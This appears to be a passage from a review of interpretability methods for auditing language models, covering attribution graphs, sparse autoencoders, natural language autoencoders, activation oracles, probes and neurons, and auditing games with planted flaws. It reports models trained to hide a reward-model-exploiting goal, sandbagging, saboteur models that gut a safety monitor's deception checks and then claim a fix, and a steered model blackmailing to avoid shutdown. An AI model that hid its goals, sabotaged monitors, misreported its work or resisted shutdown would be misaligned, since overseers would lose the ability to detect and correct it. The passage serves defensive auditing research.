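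A graph normally contains only active features, but a feature can also matter because something has suppressed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known names suppress "can't answer" features. If a model misbehaves because a protective feature is inactive, an auditor would have to find that feature by comparing the prompt with one that activates it.

The features in a graph also depend heavily on the prompt. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a graph for a sentence about a war that began in 1711, which GPT-2 Small had to complete with a later year. Goodfire examined up to 160 of the most influential features in a catalogue of 589,824. One of them influenced the answer only when the war began between 1706 and 1714, so a graph for a war that began in 1750 would not have included it. Similarly, Ameisen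 and colleagues studied twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that no single feature was active on all of them.

They deal with this by grouping related features by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that would reduce the work.

Repeating the search can also give a different circuit for the same behavior. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small models, using groups of words ranging from common to rare. The circuits differed even between searches that used words of similar frequency, yet they seemed to perform the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These circuits consist of whole attention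 heads and MLP blocks, so the result may not apply to features. Auditors still have reason to repeat the search and keep what recurs, and to be cautious about dismissing a feature because it is missing from one circuit.

Rewording the prompt is another useful check. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, propose measuring the effect $s$ of the same intervention on several paraphrases and computing

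$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The consistency is 1 if the effect is always the same. If suppressing a feature lowers a score by 2 points on two paraphrases and has no effect on two others, the variance is 1, the average of $s^2$ is 2, and the consistency is 0.5.

### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced circuits in a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about a study in which reward models gave high scores to answers with certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to produce some of those quirks and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to produce quirks that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

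The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on general text and the invented documents, but not on chats. One feature fired almost exclusively on passages about the study or the quirks. It also fired on all 100 short chats tested, whatever the topic. When the researchers removed the chat format from the same 100 messages, it fired on only one, a request for a poem, and one of the quirks was about poems. Five other features related to the quirks fired on 19% to 100% of the chats and on at most 3% of the unformatted messages.

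An auditor who looked only at the main feature's activity in chats could easily mistake it for one that tracks chat formatting. The graphs show that in chats it receives input from features for the chat format and, together with features for the topic, activates features that add something to a finished answer.

| Behavior | Normally | With the quirk features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task after a poem | about 48% | about 12% |
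| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The last two rows come from 50 sampled answers. The researchers also asked for the best ingredient in soup, and the model answered "Chocolate". In that graph, the quirk features contributed only weakly, and stronger paths led from ordinary cooking features directly to "chocolate". Further training had apparently built the habit into how the model handles recipes. The quirk features' weak contribution was still decisive, since suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

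This is good evidence that a circuit can link odd behaviors in unrelated conversations to a shared cause. It doesn't show that an auditor could find the goal this way, because the researchers already knew the goal and chose answers that displayed it. Lindsey and colleagues caution against relying on the method for safety audits because it could easily miss the relevant computation, so finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

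### Ranking candidates by downstream connections

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but researchers can also estimate how features are connected across many texts. Ameisen and colleagues start with a fixed weight $V_{ij}$, which measures how well the direction that feature $i$ writes matches the direction that feature $j$ reads. Many large weights are misleading because they connect features that are never active together. The researchers therefore multiply the weight by a measure of joint activity:

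$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the average activity of $i$, weighted toward tokens where $j$ is active. In a hypothetical example, a weight of 5 between features that never fire together scores 0, while a weight of 0.5 scores 2 if $i$ has an average activity of 4 when $j$ fires. This measure handles suppression poorly because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

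In May 2026, Anthropic tested whether a list of downstream features helps predict which feature will steer a model. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A group's score is the correct feature's rank minus 1, divided by the number of features in the group minus 1, so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

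| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and its logit-lens words | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the activating texts, Opus did little better than guessing. Downstream features helped more than logit-lens words, but the improvement was modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.457 means the correct feature ranked 2.8 on average, and 0.355 means it ranked 2.4. Guessing would give an average rank of 3.

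Ten groups is also a very small sample. Opus ranked each group several times with the features listed in different orders, but that mainly reduces the effect of order. If its rankings were consistent within each group but unrelated to the right answer, the average over ten groups would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12. The best score is 0.145 below 0.5, so it could be partly luck. Comparisons between the rows are somewhat more reliable because every row uses the same groups. Each group had exactly one correct feature, while an auditor's real shortlist might have several or none. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

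#### The desperation features

The same post describes a test on Claude Haiku 4.5 that is closer to an audit. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes this as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation, with similar activating texts and logit-lens words, and wanted to know whether amplifying any of them would lead to blackmail.

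Only one candidate feature had downstream features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing desperation. Amplifying that one made the model blackmail the person, but amplifying the others had no effect. Downstream connections might also help separate features for lying as a topic from features for a model's own lies.

This is a single case, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the steered model chose blackmail. Like other steering results, it doesn't show whether the feature would cause blackmail in ordinary use. The researchers also began with a known kind of misconduct and a concept that might cause it. Downstream connections helped them choose among the desperation features, but an auditor who hadn't thought of desperation would first have to find those features some other way.

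## What auditing games show about finding the relevant features

An auditing game tests whether someone can find a model's flaw without knowing what to look for. One group trains a model to have a flaw and keeps the flaw secret. Another group, or an AI agent, then searches for it with a fixed set of tools.

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model, so they know what the auditor should find. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. In a game, researchers can count the misses and test whether adding or removing a tool changes the success rate.

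Anthropic's first auditing game, from March 2025, used a model with a hidden goal of exploiting reward models' supposed biases. Lindsey and colleagues later traced this model's circuits. *AuditBench*, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the goal. The available tools included an SAE trained on the model's activations.

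A feature leads an auditor to a flaw only if the catalogue contains the feature, the tool displays it, the auditor notices it, and the auditor correctly guesses the flaw from it. If each step succeeds 70% of the time once the previous one has, the feature leads to the flaw only 24% of the time ($0.7^4$). A low success rate in a game is therefore weak evidence that the catalogue lacks relevant features. Conversely, people who already know the answer may find a striking feature that an auditor would have overlooked.

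### Features found by people who knew the answer

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the first game so that other researchers could study it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 reward-model biases.
2. They sampled several answers to each prompt and scored them by how many biases they exploited. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another, to favor the high-scoring answers. They left five biases out of this stage.
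3. They had Claude question the model about its goals, and used DPO again to favor answers that concealed the goal over answers that confessed it.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often, so it had apparently learned a general aim, like the original. After the third stage, it almost never revealed its secret, even when Claude already had that information or wrote the beginning of the model's answer.

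Two tricks from the original game also failed in the replication, which took 100 samples with each. In the original game, having the model write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. At a 1.2% success rate, 100 samples would contain no successes about 30% of the time, so only the second trick's failure is good evidence that the new model hides its goal better.

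Sheshadri and colleagues then looked inside the model with a public SAE trained on the original Llama. For each feature $i$, they added up its activity on the assistant token, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, over all the prompts $p$ in their DPO data:

$$S_i = \sum_{p} f_i(x_p)$$

They examined the 20 features with the highest totals, or 0.03% of the 65,536 in the catalogue. One of them, feature 30277, fired in chats when the model exploited a bias by putting a country's population in parentheses, writing needless decimals, recommending films or urging the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents, including their descriptions of the biases.

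In the original Llama, the same feature fired mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and on some text about machine learning. An auditor who looked up the text that usually activates the feature would probably not have investigated further.

This is good evidence that an existing catalogue can contain a feature that tracks a flaw planted later, but much weaker evidence that the feature would help an auditor. The researchers knew the list of biases, so they could recognize that decimals and film recommendations belonged together. They didn't run an auditing game on the new model, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team uncover the goal. The evidence also concerns the feature's activity, not its effect on the model's behavior. The 43 concealment features in *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession* come from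 the same model, and the researcher who found them also knew what the model was hiding.

The ranking simply added up raw activity, which favors features that are active at the start of any chat, whatever the model's goal. Ranking features by how much their activation differs from the original Llama would remove many of these and show whether training had changed how the model uses feature 30277.

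*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar discovery after a real game. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a capability test. The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too much time. Afterward, the researchers found features in a model called Cedar that were considerably more active on capability tests than in ordinary chats. One was labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". The difference was especially large compared with the original Llama 3.3 70B and with Cedar after a password had unlocked its full ability.

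The researchers think the auditors might have read this as evidence of sandbagging, but they disagree about how useful SAEs would have been. However, the locked Cedar gives more wrong answers than either comparison model, so a feature for doubtful information could be more active even if the errors weren't deliberate. A weaker model that made the same errors without sandbagging would be a better control.

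### Agents that play the game repeatedly

People vary in skill, and they can play a particular game only once because afterward they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic built AI agents that can play the same game many times, starting fresh each time. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal of the model from the first game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions.

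The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Anthropic dealt with this by running many agents in parallel and combining their findings, which raised the success rate substantially, to 42%. If the runs were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time, and ten would do so 75% of the time. So if Anthropic pooled many more than four runs, either the agents kept making the same mistakes or correct findings got lost among the wrong ones.

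Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning the auditing game. In one run, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by checking the model's behavior, so the internal evidence only had to suggest the hypothesis.

This game was unusually favorable to both tools. The training data included documents that describe the biases outright, so searching it could reveal the answer almost directly. In the human game, the SAE had been trained on those documents too, which gave it many chances to form features for the biases. Anthropic also developed and tested the agents on the same game. It took precautions against overfitting but says the results may still be unrepresentative.

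### AuditBench

AuditBench tests tools on a wider range of flaws, using an SAE that was not built for any of them. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another passes off hardcoded answers to impossible programming problems as complete solutions.

The researchers instilled each of 14 behaviors using either documents describing it or example conversations displaying it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate answers without a confession, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalizes answers with one. Combining the 14 behaviors with the four kinds of training produced 56 models.

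The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then names up to ten possible behaviors, and it succeeds if any of them is right. With each of 13 tool settings, it made 16 attempts on each model, for a total of 896 attempts per setting.

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% with chat alone and over 50% with the best tools. They later found faulty examples in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. The table gives the overall rates from their revised paper.

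| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's side, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

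None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Text completion has the model continue raw text with no chat format, and sampling the user's side has it write a user's message. These methods were effective because a second model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all. Without the second model, they did no better than chat.

Five of the settings used the model's internals: the SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

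| Training of the audited model | Chat alone | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | 40.2% | +6.7 points |
| Conversations, then SFT | 33.5% | +0.9 points |
| Documents, then KTO | not stated | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, then KTO | not stated | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the average change over all 56 is close to zero. But steering toward honesty lowered the success rate by 13 points, partly because the steered models often admitted to flaws they didn't have, so the other four tools must have raised it by about three points on average. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best. The SAE and the logit lens helped little with any kind of training.

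#### How the SAE tool chose features

The SAE tool gave the agent a fixed report on each model. The researchers ran the model on 50 prompts, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?", and listed the 50 most active features at layer 50 for every token. If the prompts averaged 40 tokens, the list would have 100,000 entries per model. Haiku 4.5 then shortened the list in two steps.

Haiku first read the feature labels and discarded any that seemed low-level or syntactic. It was told to exclude a feature when in doubt. The features to exclude were those for punctuation, single words, linking words and code syntax, but also explanatory text, role instructions and generic AI behavior. Haiku could keep features for specific topics, goals or anything surprising. It then scored how well the features on each token fit a common theme, from 0 to 1, and dropped every token that scored below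 0.4. It was also told to reject themes such as a model's identity or an assistant's communication style.

This is a direct attempt to separate the relevant features from those for spelling and syntax, but it could discard important ones. For example, OpenAI's assistant persona feature and the linking-words feature that produced confessions in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game could easily fail the first filter.

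The filters also make some of the planted behaviors harder to find through features. Haiku was instructed to reject features that describe communication styles, which include flattery, self-promotion and growing peppiness. This matters little for flattery and self-promotion, because the agent reliably finds them through chat.

Some filtering was probably unavoidable, because Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of the internal tools too long and noisy for agents to use directly. They chose the 0.4 threshold by measuring, on 12 of the models, how often the features on a token gave strong evidence of the true behavior. They applied the label filter before this test, so the test doesn't show how much useful evidence that filter removed.

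The tool's best example is a model that expresses skepticism about AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. On the version trained with documents and SFT, the agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE report. The report listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model showed the bias.

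That is an improvement, but the model was one of the 12 the researchers had used to tune the tool. The flaw also concerns a specific topic, the kind of thing the filters keep. Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles succeeded 14 times, and text completion with generated prompts succeeded 15 times.

#### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave a language model a description of the true behavior along with a tool's output, and asked whether the output would help someone discover that behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call a tool-to-agent gap.

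Agents can see a relevant feature and still fail to identify the flaw, as happened with the model that hardcodes answers to programming problems. The SAE report included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the flaw. The agents saw it but asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, without testing for hardcoded answers.

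Long lists make this worse because the agent doesn't know which entries matter. Suppose a report covers 100 themes, only one of them is relevant, and the agent has time to test ten. If it can't tell them apart, it has a 10% chance of testing the relevant one. The SAE report didn't help much with this choice because it ranked features only by their activity in the flawed model. Many of the prompts also asked about secrets and hidden agendas, so features for those subjects would probably be active in a sound model too. Again, a comparison with the original Llama should remove many of the irrelevant features.

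The agent also couldn't look up which features were active on prompts it wrote, so a behavior that needs a particular trigger might never appear in the report. One model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it and treats other users normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. Sampling the user's side of the conversation with generated prompts worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the two SFT-trained versions, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The fixed prompts may never have activated a feature for this behavior, so the SAE's failure doesn't show that the catalogue lacks one.

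Agents had similar trouble with evidence from outside the model. When they could use text completion without generated prompts, they never tried it in two-thirds of the runs. With access to Petri's results, they detected a model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but they detected a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as those that didn't, and much of their questioning followed Petri's ideas.

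AuditBench therefore measures how much one particular feature report helps one small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. A better report would also help, such as one that let the agent choose the prompts and compare the results with the original model.

### Catching saboteurs from transcripts

Anthropic ran another game to check its audits of new models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign versions and asked a human auditor to identify the saboteurs.

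An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and a summary report for each model. The auditor had two hours to review this material and correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or benign. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 tries on average. The auditor estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic, and below 50% for each benign model.

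The evidence Treutlein and colleagues describe came from transcripts and scores, not internal features. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the functions that detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that it had fixed the service. In another, a model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

Working alone, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined results from thousands of transcripts into a report and average scores. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor with a long list of features faces a similar problem, since an average or a summary can hide a few important entries.

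This game doesn't show whether auditors need internal evidence to catch saboteurs in general. The three models weren't trained to hide their behavior from auditors, and all of them sometimes sabotaged openly. Internal evidence would matter more for a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

The game was harder than AuditBench in that it included models without a planted flaw. An AuditBench agent knows that each model has a planted flaw and can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a real audit, investigating nine false leads would take time, and there might be no flaw to find. A feature report that suggests many plausible problems could therefore look more useful in AuditBench than in practice.

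### How closely planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. A flaw that develops during ordinary training might be more diffuse. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same flaws using different training methods to test how much the method matters.

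The researchers used two models with about a billion parameters each and three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mostly from how they had planted it.

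Activation oracles gave the clearest result. The researchers ran each model on prompts unrelated to its quirk and had an investigator guess the quirk from the oracle's descriptions.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Quirk mixed into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Learned by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk | 16.3% |

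The second row is the closest to a natural flaw. The researchers repeated one stage of the model's original training with less than 2.5% of the data changed, instead of training a finished model further. With most of the tools, these models were among the hardest to interpret. Diluting the quirk's training data with unrelated text had no consistent effect, so a mixed dataset doesn't guarantee a realistic test.

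Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but found "little valid signal" and left them out of the main comparison, so the table can't show how much the training method changes how useful a feature catalogue is. The models were small and the quirks benign, and a hidden goal in a much larger model could behave differently.

If natural flaws are as diffuse as these results suggest, games with narrowly trained models overstate how easily auditors would find them. But AuditBench may understate how much SAEs would help, because it used an SAE trained on the original Llama, before anyone planted the flaws. A natural flaw would already be in the model when researchers trained the SAE, so the SAE would have some chance of learning a dedicated feature for it. That chance might be small, since SAEs tend to miss rare concepts.

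*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) takes a more direct approach by studying behavior that nobody planted. It used an automated system to find unexpected behavior in language models and test explanations of it by editing the prompts. Agents were then asked to predict how the edits would change the behavior. Those with tools that read activations predicted no better than those that only read the transcript. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding an unknown flaw, so this is indirect evidence about audits. But it gives some reason to doubt that the successes with planted flaws will carry over to natural ones.

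## Auditing model internals without a feature catalogue

An auditor without a feature catalogue can have another language model describe the model's activations in ordinary text, use a simple classifier to check them for one chosen property, or study the model's own neurons in place of learned features. In an auditing game that tested text descriptions and SAE features on the same model, only the text descriptions helped agents find a hidden goal. Classifiers also tend to beat SAEs when the auditor already knows what to detect. The best remaining argument for a catalogue is that it can reveal things nobody thought to look for, using little compute per token.

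### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector from a few catalogue entries. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds it from a written description. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector $R(z)$. Training minimizes the average of

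$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries. They show Claude Opus 4.5 a piece of text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text stops, then train the verbalizer to write that summary from the activation alone. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it also teaches the verbalizer Claude's guesses about how language models think, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

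The descriptions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage and 60% to 80% after full training. Paraphrasing or translating them into French lowers the variance explained only slightly, so the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning, not in a hidden code.

Edited descriptions can also steer a model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who grabbed a carrot, the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", though the steering worked cleanly only about half the time.

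A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't name the new answer. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt.

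### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found some when they searched the training data. This is the audit's strongest case because the confirmation came from outside the NLA.

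In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 in advance. They referred to deception only on the token where Opus gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the arithmetic part of this account, with features for "ends with 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92", but it didn't test the conclusion about deception.

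The researchers also looked for signs that Opus recognized tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description for any of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Only 2 of 50 real coding sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering toward or away from test awareness raised or lowered it as expected.

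The percentages mean little on their own because a single flagged token is enough to flag a transcript. If the method wrongly flagged 0.2% of tokens, independently of one another, it would flag $1 - 0.998^{50}$, or about 10%, of transcripts with no test awareness. Sampling can also miss the relevant tokens. In a blackmail test, the NLA indicated test awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own written statements did. The method is better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often test awareness occurs.

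#### False descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage on Korean history, one description cited a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs on neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improves.

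Those checks only cover claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something from the activation that the audited model never worked out. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbalizer may invent the thinking an auditor wants to monitor. By contrast, an SAE feature's activity is a simple calculation from the activation vector, even if its label is wrong.

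### NLAs and SAEs in the same auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two tools on the model from Anthropic's first auditing game, which exploits the supposed biases of reward models. They trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer, on general text without the invented documents about those biases. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, and succeeded if its report established that the model contained knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the invented study.

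Agents with the NLA could do this without access to the training data. The SAE didn't reliably raise the success rate in any setting. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports showed no feature for the idea that connects them. In a typical successful run with the NLA, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Most of these descriptions appeared on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where earlier researchers had also found features related to the goal.

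The NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of a model that had been trained on the invented documents. The SAE could learn only from activations on text that never mentioned them. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents and failed with one trained without them, so the result partly repeats a known gap. The comparison is still fair for auditing, because an auditor always has the model and usually doesn't know which documents to add to an SAE's training text.

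Other details make the result less general. The researchers chose the layer using earlier work on the same model, and NLAs trained at a later layer named specific biases but not reward models. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more quirks. When the agents could search only the pretraining documents, they did well without the NLA, and adding it didn't help. These findings all come from one model with one planted goal.

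### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether it encodes that the model is being evaluated. The training examples need known answers. In one example, a user tells an assistant to talk about quantum paradoxes in its next reply. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation that follows and must describe how the assistant is engaging the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Karvonen and colleagues with naming activation oracles and showing that they answer better if they first learn to reconstruct the surrounding text from activations.

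On AuditBench, activation oracles were among the most useful internal tools, while the SAE helped little. The oracles gave the agent a direct answer and the SAE gave it a long filtered list, so the comparison covers the form of the output as well as how much information each tool extracts.

An auditor's question can bias the oracle by hinting at an answer. If asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason about memorable brand names. They used a single narrow dataset, so more careful training might reduce these errors.

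Oracles also require the auditor to have some idea of what to ask. In the language-switching case, the researchers doubt they would have thought of the right question before they saw Russian mentioned in the NLA's output. Both tools may also be unable to report what a model can't put into words, possibly including the trigger for a hidden backdoor.

### Probes

A probe is much simpler. It computes a score from the activation vector,

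$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and flags the text if the score is above zero. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit $w$ and $b$ to separate them. Like an SAE feature, the probe has one direction, but the fitting aims at the labelled property instead of at rebuilding the whole vector.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected SAEs to help classifiers cope with unfamiliar text, because a classifier that uses a few interpretable features should rely less on accidental cues. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this prediction "by and large seems to have been false". SAEs did similarly poorly at removing selected knowledge from a model (unlearning). Other comparisons from the period also often favored methods trained on labelled examples.

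Reconstruction error may be one reason. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, a probe's score has two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e + b - b$$

The constant cancels in any comparison between two texts, so only the differences in the other parts matter. In an invented example, deceptive answers score 2.0 points higher than honest ones on average, and 0.6 of that comes from $w \cdot e$. A classifier that uses only the SAE's reconstruction would have the remaining 1.4 points to tell them apart. The DeepMind result doesn't show that losing $w \cdot e$ was the cause.

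These comparisons cover only tasks that already have labels. Probes need carefully chosen data, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, and they detect correlations, which may not drive the model's behavior. An auditor who doesn't suspect deception wouldn't fit a deception probe.

### Individual neurons

The oldest candidates for units of study are the model's own neurons. The MLP block in each layer computes an activity $a_j$ for each neuron and adds

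$$\sum_j a_j\, w_j$$

to the residual stream, where $w_j$ is a fixed vector for neuron $j$. This looks like an SAE's decoder, except that the vectors belong to the model and nobody has to train anything to get them. The model's design also fixes the number of neurons, so an auditor can't change the share of relevant ones by training a wider catalogue.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons for safety work. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. The J-lens resembles the logit lens but accounts for later layers by averaging Jacobians, which are tables of slopes that show how a small change at one layer affects what comes later. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved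 version that works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give noisy readouts.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than probes trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. So neurons are a reasonable choice for detection when an auditor has no labels, but probes are better when labels exist.

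Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with planted backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, including with methods that look only at the weights. Such methods could help find a behavior that no test prompt triggers, where AuditBench's fixed SAE report was weak. But the comparison requires the original model, and all of these flaws were planted.

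#### Are neurons readable after all?

Many researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that what a neuron adds to the output is often simpler than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a password-cracking tool and to a question about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, but its automated description doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

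*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised a Qwen model's average loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate them, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart closely related passages.

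An auditor can't ignore weak activations just because removing them raised the average loss only slightly. If removing them ruined the model's predictions on one token in 10,000, raising the loss there by 5 points, the average would rise by only 0.0005. A rare lie or refusal could easily depend on those tokens.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for confusing neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons' positive or negative sides have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. If he is right, the problem that SAEs work around mostly doesn't exist.

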